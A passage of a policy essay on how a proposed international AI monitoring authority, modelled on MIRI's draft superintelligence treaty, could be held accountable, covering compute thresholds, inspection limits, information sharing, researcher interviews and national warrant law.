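# Accountability and Checks on an International AI Monitoring Authority

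## The proposed authority and the powers to be checked

An international AI monitoring authority is a proposed intergovernmental body that would inspect the data centres where companies and governments train large AI systems, approve or stop that training, and revise the technical rules it applies. No such body exists, but researchers and campaign groups have been drafting designs for one, most of them since 2023, drawing heavily on the treaties that govern nuclear and chemical weapons. The authority would have access to some of the world's most secretive commercial and military facilities and could halt work there, so its charter (the treaty articles and annexes that create it and set its powers) would also have to limit those powers.

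*International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI, counted forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them under seven institutional models. The most detailed treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. This text, the MIRI draft, has fifteen articles with commentary and is specific enough to test clause by clause.

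### Why its supporters want one

Scher and colleagues base their case for the authority on the danger of artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They argue that nobody knows how to give such a system safe goals. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from the leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The survey measures only opinions about a technology that does not exist yet, but that is enough for their argument, because they hold that a 10% risk of extinction already justifies a halt.

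Others propose a similar institution to address a broader list of harms. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) include cyberattacks and help with biological weapons alongside loss of human control, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely or imminent the worst cases are.

Scholefield and colleagues collect the usual reasons why a national regulator would not be enough: the supply chain for AI hardware crosses borders, so do the harms, and governments that compete with one another may neglect safety. On competition, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that a pact binding only those two countries might last a couple of years before the next competitor drew level. Each government would also suspect the other of cheating,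 which is why the inspectors are needed.

Some doubt that states will ever agree to this. In a 2024 paper that Scholefield and colleagues discuss, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment point to geopolitical rivalry and slow treaty ratification, and expect non-binding declarations to come first.

### How computing makes monitoring possible

AI software is easy to copy and hide. The hardware that produces it is not, and every serious monitoring proposal exploits the difference.

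Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of calculations it takes. Models trained with more calculations tend to be more capable, though researchers cannot guarantee that this pattern will continue. Regulators therefore use the count as a first filter. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

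Calculations on that scale need thousands of specialised chips, which few firms can make. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the sole maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs. They add that China is building its own supply chain. The buildings that house the finished chips use a lot of power. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. These are informed guesses that no inspectorate has yet tested.

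Inside the building, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so if the links were slowed, the owner could still run old models but could hardly train new ones. Power readings, cameras and repeat runs of a declared job would supply further evidence. Remote monitoring that an owner could not defeat would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 estimate, put it two to five years of development away. Until it is ready, either inspectors must be on site all the time or the chips must be switched off.

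A fixed limit would also soon let through models it once stopped, because algorithms keep improving. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take about 10^22 in a little over four years. The authority's designers therefore want it to revise its own limits and to restrict the research that weakens them. Giving an inspectorate these powers is awkward, because it could then widen its own jurisdiction.

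### The machinery of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft creates two bodies for the states that join it (the parties). The first is a governing council (the draft's Executive Council), which begins with only the United States and China as members but may admit others. It sets policy and the budget, appoints the director-general, and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected sites. Its decisions need consensus, and each member can veto the staff's decisions. The staff form the second body, a secretariat (the Coalition Technical Body) under the director-general. Its seven divisions do work that includes tracking chips, checking how owners use them, and controlling research. Scher and colleagues keep the council small on purpose, because fewer states then have to agree to a change and because no agreement would work without the United States and China.

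Developers need no permission for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and are monitored. The draft forbids larger runs, though the secretariat may grant exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. Further training of models that predate the treaty has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, because many such models are already public and cannot be recalled. These limits would constrain developers immediately. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10^24.

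A second set of rules covers hardware. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Such a cluster cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and, according to MIRI's *Summary*, is about the size that a well-funded university laboratory owns. The threshold follows from the training limits. One H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice as many in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic. At half the 8-bit speed, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. The owner of a 16-chip cluster, which need not be declared, could therefore reach the monitored band, which starts at 10^22 operations, in 7.3 days, but would have to run the machines undisturbed for two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24. The draft also forbids owners to network small clusters together, since that would shorten these times.

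Suppose Brazil is a party and a company there plans a training run of 10^23 FLOP. Brazil must report the run to the secretariat beforehand and provide all the training code, supervised access to all the data and an estimate of the total calculations. The company needs the consent of two foreign governments as well as the authority's, because inspectors representing the United States and China, physically present at the site, must each approve in writing. Either side may refuse or demand changes, and the draft does not list the grounds for doing so. The inspectors also confirm that the code uses only techniques on a list that the secretariat maintains. During the run, the secretariat can call for copies of the partly trained model, and it can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, if the results worry it.

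Parties would have 120 days to gather their clusters into declared facilities and file a register of them, which they would update at least every 90 days. The secretariat would approve each transfer of AI chips and monitor the factories, and the council could cap the number of chips made worldwide each year.

The research rules go further than the hardware articles. They cover work that would make general-purpose training much more powerful or much cheaper, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips or ways of making them. The secretariat classes this work as either controlled research, which parties monitor, or banned research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend these as necessary to stop people getting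 around a limit on computation. The boundary depends on whether the work materially advances towards superintelligence, and the secretariat can move it, subject to the council's veto.

If the council concludes that a party has broken the treaty, it can order the party to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action. In the draft, "protective action" means sabotage, seizure or military force used to stop prohibited AI development. A party with credible evidence may also take protective action on its own initiative, and the council reviews that action afterwards.

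### What other proposals would hand over

The obvious model for such an authority is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. The MIRI draft copies its governing board and its mix of cameras, seals and visits. The International Superintelligence Agency, proposed in *Article III* of the treaty text on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, imitates the IAEA most closely, but that text is an earlier version of the MIRI draft and so is not an independent comparison. As its notes show, the IAEA had existed for more than a decade when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new work, whereas an AI treaty would have to create its inspectorate and give it all its powers in one document.

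*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) takes a slower route to the same type of agency. Its parties would first accept the cap and then promise to negotiate an organisation to enforce it. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti co-wrote and the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, sets out a plan to hold off superintelligence for twenty years. Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty, under which development continues unless auditors find an unacceptable risk.

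| Proposal | What it controls | Who decides | What the international body could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues | Training from 10^22 FLOP, clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, some research | Governing council and secretariat | Inspect, approve, pause, change technical limits, rule on breaches |
| *A Narrow Path* | Steps towards superintelligence, including AI systems that improve other AI systems | National governments first, international institutions in a second phase | Oversee AI development and keep the controls in place despite rivalry between states |
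| The conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues | Models above a threshold still to be set | A network of national AI safety institutes | Perhaps carry out inspections; states enforce pauses |
| The compute cap of Miotti and Wasil | Training above 10^21 FLOP | Parties, at a meeting held at least yearly | Enforce the treaty and update its two thresholds, once parties have agreed to create it |

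Who decides matters more for accountability than the thresholds do. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models, and it already answers to a minister, an auditor and usually a court. If the institutes keep the decision, as in the conditional treaty, those national controls still apply, though their strength varies greatly between countries. A MIRI-style authority takes the decision away from national bodies, so its charter has to create new controls.

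### Where governments stand in late 2026

Governments have agreed to far less than the proposed authority. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and not legally enforceable.

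Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" whose next exchange is due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The Chinese statement called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither arrangement entitles one state to enter the other's data centres. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path to a treaty in which secure channels between officials come in the second stage, joint tests of verification in the third and the treaty itself in the fourth.

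The United Nations has its own multi-year discussion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no inspectors. Its second session will take place in May 2027, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026).

### What accountability means between states

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) treats a power-holder as accountable only if somebody is entitled to apply standards to its conduct, judge whether it has met them, and penalise it if it has not. For any power in a charter, a drafter can therefore ask to whom the authority answers, for what, and with what sanction. A charter that requires only an annual report, which nobody can act on, settles at most the second question.

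Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability, which works after the event, from checks, which prevent an act. A veto over a new threshold is a check, while dismissing the official who abused the old threshold is a form of accountability. The prospect of dismissal may restrain the next official.

There is no world electorate to dismiss officials, so the two authors list seven substitutes. Under the MIRI draft, four of these give power over the authority to the United States and China. Three work through the council. Hierarchical accountability is a superior's power to remove an official, and the council can recall the director-general. Supervisory accountability is one body's oversight of another, and the council oversees the secretariat. Fiscal accountability is control through funding, and only council members fund the regular budget. The fourth, peer accountability, is scrutiny by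 counterpart organisations, and the United States and China each run a parallel verification effort and receive everything the secretariat collects.

The remaining forms of accountability are weak. Legal accountability requires a court or something like one, and the fifteen articles create none; disputes go to the council. Market accountability depends on customers or investors who can go elsewhere, but the inspectorate has a monopoly. Public reputation is a check only to the extent that outsiders know what the body does, and the draft keeps the details of its model tests confidential unless the director-general decides otherwise.

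### Who has a claim on the authority

Grant and Keohane argue that people can demand an account from a power-holder either because they delegated the power or because its decisions affect them. The MIRI draft does well at making the authority accountable to two states as delegators, but many more parties have a claim because its decisions affect them.

Parties without a council seat accept every duty in the treaty, and the council can amend the text by its own consensus. Those parties may raise a concern or recommend an amendment, which the council must consider but may reject. Firms have less direct access, since the treaty binds states and a company would normally have to act through its government. Yet firms open their code and data to inspectors, and they lose money if the inspectors refuse a harmless run or leak a secret. That is a reason to give firms a hearing, but not a share of control,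 since they also gain from lax rules.

The powers affect individuals most directly. The draft allows interviews with researchers, checks on their employment and auditors inside their workplaces, and it requires each party to punish banned research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the top conferences draw about 70,000 attendees, which indicates how many people these measures might affect. People who report violations depend on the authority to keep their names secret. Others may never learn that inspectors examined a training set containing their personal data. Concerns that such monitoring could serve authoritarian governments apply first to these people.

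The public is harmed if the authority overreaches by blocking useful AI or conducting unnecessary surveillance, and also if it misses a dangerous training run. If the MIRI draft's premises are right, a missed run could do irreversible harm, and a penalty imposed afterwards would be worthless. To prevent that harm, the public depends on checks that operate beforehand, and on enough information to tell whether they are operating.

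## Limiting what inspectors may see and how it may be used

Inspectors gain power over a company or state by learning its secrets, long before the authority refuses a training run or accuses anyone of cheating. A charter therefore has to limit what inspectors may see, who receives the information, and what the recipients may do with it. How tight these limits should be depends largely on whether one fears a worldwide surveillance body more than a hidden training run.

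### The fear of a worldwide surveillance power

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considered whether a totalitarian order might one day cover the whole world and last. On the economics website Econlib (2008), he put the chance at 5% that such a government will emerge within a thousand years and then survive for a thousand or more. He admitted that the figure, which nobody can test, involves guesswork. Drafters can make more use of his argument that turning to world government to manage global catastrophes could lead to something worse.

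Caplan noted on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. China let its people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Some subjects of both regimes escaped to the outside world, and others learned from it that people could live differently. Under a worldwide order, there would be no outside world to escape to or learn from.

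An AI authority would be much narrower than a world government, since it would regulate one technology and have no general police force. But under the MIRI draft, a researcher who thought the ban unjustified could not move abroad and carry on. The parties would normally refuse AI chips to states outside the treaty, and those states would face protective action if they pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues intend this because they believe that a single project anywhere could kill everyone.

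Critics also fear that the authority's powers will outlast their purpose or expand beyond it. The draft has no end date, and its case for banning research shows how monitoring could spread. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the authority would have to cut its threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year, below two after two years, and roughly 0.6 after three. Scher and colleagues accept that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". They propose banning research that makes algorithms more efficient, which would shift surveillance from computers to researchers. If the ban failed to stop all such research, the authority would come under pressure to monitor both.

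In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Axios (2025) discussed the remark alongside the UN's new dialogue on AI governance and observed that the United States might stay outside any global agreement on how to respond to an AI disaster. Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi and complained that bureaucracy would hold back the adoption of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He is mainly worried about control and growth, whereas Caplan is worried about tyranny. Any charter would have to satisfy Kratsios or his successors, because the authority cannot work without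 the United States.

### The case for intrusive inspection

The best-known argument for broad surveillance comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One example would be a way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Bostrom argues that a civilisation would not survive such a discovery if its police mostly acted after a crime and its governments could not reliably cooperate. It would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before the invention arrives.

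Bostrom works out what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and he also discusses the danger of oppression. *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, published in The Daily Economy, finds his argument unpersuasive. Its title refers to the risk that a surveillance system built to prevent catastrophe would be ready for use by whichever ruler inherited it.

For AI, the argument currently supports less than watching everybody because, according to the treaty designers' evidence, dangerous training still needs large sites that inspectors can watch. Bostrom's example of a bomb that people could make at home would apply to AI only if the computation needed for such training fell far enough, which the research ban aims to prevent.

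Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse central chip registers, the monitoring of AI training and the tracking of researchers. But they argue that an unregulated race would be worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that shared control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse.

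This reply works only if superintelligence is a real prospect within the treaty's lifetime. A reader who doubts that will see a certain harm weighed against an unlikely one. Existing surveillance offers little comfort, since it shows that governments can build such systems but does not show that anyone can restrain them. Even a reader who accepts the comparison has no reason to accept more intrusion than the treaty needs, and the draft's articles on information do not set out the three proposed safeguards in detail.

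### Size limits, purpose limits and managed access

The simplest way to limit what inspectors see is to exempt most computing from monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, confines its proposals to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. The MIRI draft starts much lower, at 16 chips. One reason to set a low threshold, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), is that better methods of distributed training could let many modest sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, act as one large one. A state that wanted to cheat would spread its work in this way, so inspectors might need to monitor fairly small data centres. Lowering the threshold gives some protection against this, but it also subjects more people who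 have no intention of cheating to monitoring.

A purpose limit restricts how information may be used after an inspector has properly obtained it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) recommends that states commit to using any such system only against genuine threats to international security, and that they write this protection into national laws or constitutions. The MIRI draft includes a purpose limit on force, which bars states from using protective action as a pretext for regime change or resource extraction. It has no equivalent for information. Its articles require inspectors to protect secrets and pass on only what is pertinent, but they do not forbid a government to use what it receives for trade disputes, espionage or military targeting.

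Inspectors and their hosts can also negotiate what a visit covers, an arrangement known in arms control as managed access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers from view, cover displays and equipment, log off computers, and let inspectors choose a random sample of rooms instead of entering all of them. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden items have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the agency's access to sites and information, also allows managed access to protect commercial secrets.

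The MIRI draft adopts the principle for data centres that matter to national security. These may have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and armed forces to demand this, because many of their computing sites exceed 16 H100-equivalents but do work unrelated to AI. They also recognise that parties may resent unequal treatment. The draft does not set criteria for "sensitive", which gives each government a motive to apply the label to anything it would rather not show inspectors.

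Another option is to let inspectors read material on site but take nothing away. This suits lists, logs and registers, but it protects software less well, because an important improvement in training may be simple enough for a competent engineer to remember. An inspector from a rival state with its own AI industry could then take that knowledge home. The host could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which engineers may read code and barring them from working for competitors for some years.

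### Proofs that reveal only compliance

All these methods still let a person see secrets. Designers would prefer a technical test that showed only whether a site had obeyed the rules.

An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, uses the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks to explain why limits on inspections are hard to agree on. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so on-site inspections would give reassurance, but they would also create chances to spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The article argues that each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive checks.

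The same trade-off between verification and secrecy is worse with AI. To check whether a run stayed below a threshold, an inspector may ask how many chips a site has, how they connect and how busy they are. The answers also show how quickly a state could mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and how a company organises its most valuable work. Analysts can combine even a plain series of compliance statements with satellite pictures and hiring records to work out the pace of a laboratory's experiments. A state must also consider what better AI tools will later extract from stored data, since improved analysis helps to catch cheats but also makes every disclosure riskier.

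The War on the Rocks article proposes "filterability" as the standard for any monitoring channel, meaning that the inspected state should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and verify for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. The article concedes that it is still conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile state.

Aarne and Petrie describe one attempt to limit what inspectors see, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). It is a second processor attached to an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It observes what the chip does and can issue a signed statement, for example that a training run used fewer than a given number of calculations, without revealing the model or the data. Other methods disclose more but are closer to being ready for use.

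| Method | What inspectors would learn | How ready it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Layout, equipment and activity at the site | Usable now, with physical access |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Wiring, but no code | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment |
| Location signals from chips | Perhaps only a chip's general location | Needs stronger chips; a stolen key would let an owner fake the signal |
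| Repeating parts of a declared job | Whether the results match, if the repeat runs on a secure site | Needs a computing site that all sides trust |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Patterns of activity | Unsolved technical problems; difficult against a determined state |
| Devices that read traffic between chips, including some flexHEG designs | Ideally, only whether the declaration is true | One flexHEG version might take under two years to design and test |
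| Security features inside the chip | Potentially the fullest record, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but states could probably defeat them |

The estimates, published in 2024 and 2025 by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues, are judgments about equipment that engineers have mostly not built or tried to defeat. Baker and colleagues conclude that owners will probably be able to get around the chip-based and attached devices until researchers have done substantially more work. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the on-chip mechanisms. If an authority began work soon, the least intrusive methods would be the least dependable.

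A government would also have to trust that the device was not a spying tool. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. They suggest that rival states design the device together, or that each supply a processor and the device lock unless the two processors agree. They also suggest testing a random sample from the factory. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 altered devices into production and testers examined one device in every 1,000, the chance of examining at least one altered device would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and the testers might still fail to recognise the sabotage.

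Aarne and Petrie claim that their system allows "only deliberate verification, not arbitrary surveillance". They mean that the owner of the chips always knows what a statement will reveal and can always refuse to make it, for instance if the demand is illegal. The target of a hidden wiretap can do neither. A charter should adopt this distinction, but although owners would still know what inspectors see, their right to refuse would be weaker than it sounds. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. Under the MIRI draft, a developer who denies access to data may lose permission to train, and chips that the secretariat cannot verify must be switched off.

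The balance changes again if the device can stop a chip as well as report on it. The MIRI draft lists remote deactivation as a possible tool, which would let the governing council disable chips whose use it cannot verify. Aarne and Petrie admit that a worldwide system for controlling computation has "significant potential for abuse". They propose building two limits into the hardware, neither of which is in the MIRI draft. A chip could keep working as long as any one of several major states licensed it, so that no single state could turn it off. The hardware could also always allow small clusters and jobs that the authorities had previously approved.

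### One declared run, from report to archive

For the Brazilian company planning a run of 10^23 FLOP, the draft requires more information than necessary. Brazil first sends the secretariat an estimate of the run's total calculations. Inspectors need this estimate and the records of chips and hours that would let them check it.

Inspectors also need to see the training code to confirm that it uses only approved techniques, and because they may later rerun part of the training. They do not need to own a copy. The draft permits review at the training facility or through "secure mechanisms" that the secretariat approves, and the second option could put the code on a server abroad. A safer rule would require on-site review unless the company consents to another method.

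The draft gives staff supervised access to all the training data, with a log of who looked at what and protection against copying. Scher and colleagues expect the data to include health records, bank data, trade secrets and classified material. They suggest reviewers might look for signs that a developer is preparing a model for a dangerous task, such as automating AI research. An automated search for these signs, with people reading a random sample, would probably be enough in most cases. Staff should get access to all the data only when they have a specific suspicion. The draft grants it from the start, although the people whose records are in the data have committed no breach.

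The model itself has the weakest protection. Inspectors may not remove storage devices or data from the facility, but the party must give the secretariat checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and, on request, the finished model. Officials may then test these at the secretariat's premises. Testing is necessary because it shows whether the thresholds still work, but removing the models is usually unnecessary, since the draft also allows tests inside monitored data centres. A central store of models from every monitored run in the world would be a very attractive target for thieves, and a theft would spread the capabilities that the treaty is meant to contain.

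A useful inspection report would state the calculations used, whether the techniques were on the approved list, what the tests found and what remained in doubt. It would not need to describe how the company cleans its data or schedules its chips. The articles set no date for deleting any of this material. The draft leaves many monitoring details to annexes, and a retention limit could go there, but because it restricts the authority, it would be safer in the main text, which the secretariat cannot change.

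### Where the information goes afterwards

Careful handling of information at the site achieves little if governments then receive everything. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in Iraq is an example of how that can damage an inspectorate. The Security Council created UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had few resources of its own and borrowed staff, aircraft and intelligence from governments. Because Iraq kept hiding material, by 1996 inspectors were carrying equipment to record the radio traffic of the units hiding it. They depended on foreign intelligence services to interpret the recordings.

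In 1999 *The Washington Post*, citing US officials and documents, reported that American intelligence technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote camera network and listened to Iraqi military communications without the commission's knowledge. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, often as an excuse for obstructing them, and the report gave the accusation substance. The inspectors had left shortly before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and UN weapons inspections did not resume until November 2002. The body that replaced UNSCOM employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from states but refused to give them information in return.

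Scher and colleagues cite UNSCOM as a precedent for using force against a state that defies inspectors, but they do not mention that one government used the inspections to spy on Iraq. Their Article X(4) openly gives the United States and China much the same kind of information that government obtained secretly. It requires the secretariat to provide them with "all information it receives or generates" and forbids it to filter or withhold anything.

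The clause is meant to guard against a dishonest secretariat. Neither power would stake its security on the honesty of an international staff, and a secretariat that could filter reports could also suppress one. If both governments can recheck the evidence, a dishonest official has little to gain by altering it. But the clause contradicts other parts of the draft. Article IX promises to keep researchers' private information as confidential as possible in reports to the council, but the council's only initial members are the two states that already receive everything. Article XIII promises that parties will not gain access to models they did not train. A checkpoint is information that the secretariat receives, so the Brazilian company cannot tell which article protects it. The clause's list of examples ends with other information "relevant to compliance", which a lawyer could read as a limit,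 though the rest of the clause suggests otherwise.

The danger is greatest for informants. If an engineer in China reported a secret training site to the secretariat, one paragraph would oblige it to protect her name and disclose it only when strictly necessary. Another, X(4), would oblige it to give whatever it received to the government she was accusing. She could report anonymously, but the details in her message might identify her. Intelligence services face a similar difficulty. If Britain submitted evidence about a hidden Chinese cluster, China would receive it and might work out the source. Scher and colleagues themselves recommend that no one be allowed to pass on shared intelligence without its originator's permission. X(4) breaks that rule, so states would probably stop sharing the information on which the draft relies.

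Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows that inspectors can be suspected of passing on confidential information even where the rules forbid it, as the IAEA's do. In June 2025 Iranian officials accused the agency of giving Israel confidential information, including the names of nuclear scientists, and Israeli strikes killed several scientists that month. No independent body has confirmed the accusation. The director-general, Rafael Grossi, denied that the agency's reporting had given grounds for an attack. The agency had itself told its board that Iran had obtained and studied confidential agency documents. Iran also complained that two inspectors had taken papers about its Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna. The agency accepted that the papers should not have left the site but denied that this had compromised the plant's security. Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation, and the law took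 effect in early July.

Iran had other reasons to shut inspectors out after the bombing, so its complaint about leaks does not fully explain the decision. The complaint did give the government a public justification. The IAEA could at least answer that its rules prohibit what Iran alleged. A secretariat working under X(4) could not say this to any party, because its rules would require it to pass every state's information to the United States and China, including each one's information to the other.

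A better clause would divide the material. Both powers would receive the measurements and test results needed to repeat the secretariat's calculations. Code, training data and models would stay at the site, where inspectors from both countries could examine them together. Informants' names, and intelligence that states had supplied in confidence, would stay sealed unless the source agreed to release them. The secretariat would log every disclosure and show the log to the party concerned, which could then check what War on the Rocks calls filterability. This arrangement would give Washington and Beijing less certainty than the present text, and they might reject it. But a third state or a company has little reason to accept the present text unless someone forces it to.

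### Interviewing and tracking researchers

Article IX's interviews, employment checks and workplace auditors cover people who may never have used a large computer. American and Chinese officials would interview people who once worked on restricted topics or now work in adjacent fields, and auditors from the two countries would work inside high-risk organisations, including former AI companies. The list of methods is open-ended, so others could be added.

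Some of this is necessary to enforce the research ban, because a few people with ordinary hardware might develop a new approach to AI, and power meters would not detect them. Baker and colleagues regard interviews and whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and well precedented, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know a secret and how well they lie. As a precedent for monitoring employment, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which paid Soviet weapons scientists to keep them in peaceful work. The Center monitored people who had chosen to take its money, whereas monitoring under Article IX is not voluntary.

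The number of people affected could vary widely depending on whom the charter covers. Scher and colleagues think that the group critical to the most advanced AI probably numbers in the hundreds. They estimate that about a million people work for the main chip companies, and that tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. They would consider extending the monitoring to chip designers if states were willing to bear the cost. A charter covering only the first group would create a specialised inspectorate, while one extending to the last would come close to what Caplan fears. The draft's phrase "adjacent areas" does not make clear how far the monitoring would extend.

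The articles also give interviewees no rights. Their home state may send an observer "to ensure no misconduct", which protects them from foreign interrogators but not from their own government. The observer may even silence them. UN inspectors faced this problem in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, when scientists were reluctant to speak without an official present. The draft does not mention a lawyer, an interpreter or a right to stay silent, although interviewees' answers could expose them to the penalties that each party must impose for restricted research.

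The charter could fix much of this without ending the interviews. It could list the specialisms covered and end the monitoring of a person's job after a fixed number of years unless the secretariat showed a reason to continue. It could let interviewees choose between an observer from their own state, an independent lawyer and a private meeting. It could also bar their governments from using their answers to punish them, which would encourage honesty. These limits would make deliberate evasion slightly easier, but inspectors would still learn from the interviews where to look.

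### Using national law to limit inspectors

Domestic law can set limits that a treaty leaves out. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, American chemical companies and some senators worried that foreign inspectors would search private property without the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Congress addressed this concern in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998.

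Under the Act, the government first asks the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials must obtain an administrative warrant from a judge, who examines how they selected the site but does not require them to suspect a crime. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires them to show probable cause and describe the place to be searched. The Act also forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. The convention allows for such rules by letting a state take account of its constitutional obligations on searches when it grants access.

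The protection can hinder inspections. The 1998 Act also allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and other governments can claim the same exception. Scher and colleagues mention the Act as a model for applying a treaty to private firms but don't discuss its warrants. Their draft requires access within 24 hours of the council's call for a challenge inspection and has no clause on constitutional limits. An American judge might need longer than that to rule on a warrant, particularly if the evidence came from an intelligence service that would not let her see it. The parties could agree beforehand which judges would hear such requests and how they would handle secret evidence. Inspectors could watch the exits while the judge decided, as the draft already allows.

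Warrants would also protect people unequally. An American company could ask an independent court to examine an inspection, but companies in China and many other countries would be much less likely to find a judge willing to overrule the state. To protect everyone subject to inspection, the charter would need its own minimum rules on consent, suspicion and the scope of a search, which national courts could add to.

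## Sharing votes and money so that no state controls the authority

Limits on inspectors protect people only if the authority applies them to every party, including the strongest. A powerful state can gain control of a treaty body by holding a veto, by holding a permanent council seat that lets it shape the agenda while other states rotate, or by paying so much of the budget that the staff hesitate to offend it. In 2002 the United States threatened to withhold its dues from the chemical weapons organization to force out its head, José Bustani.

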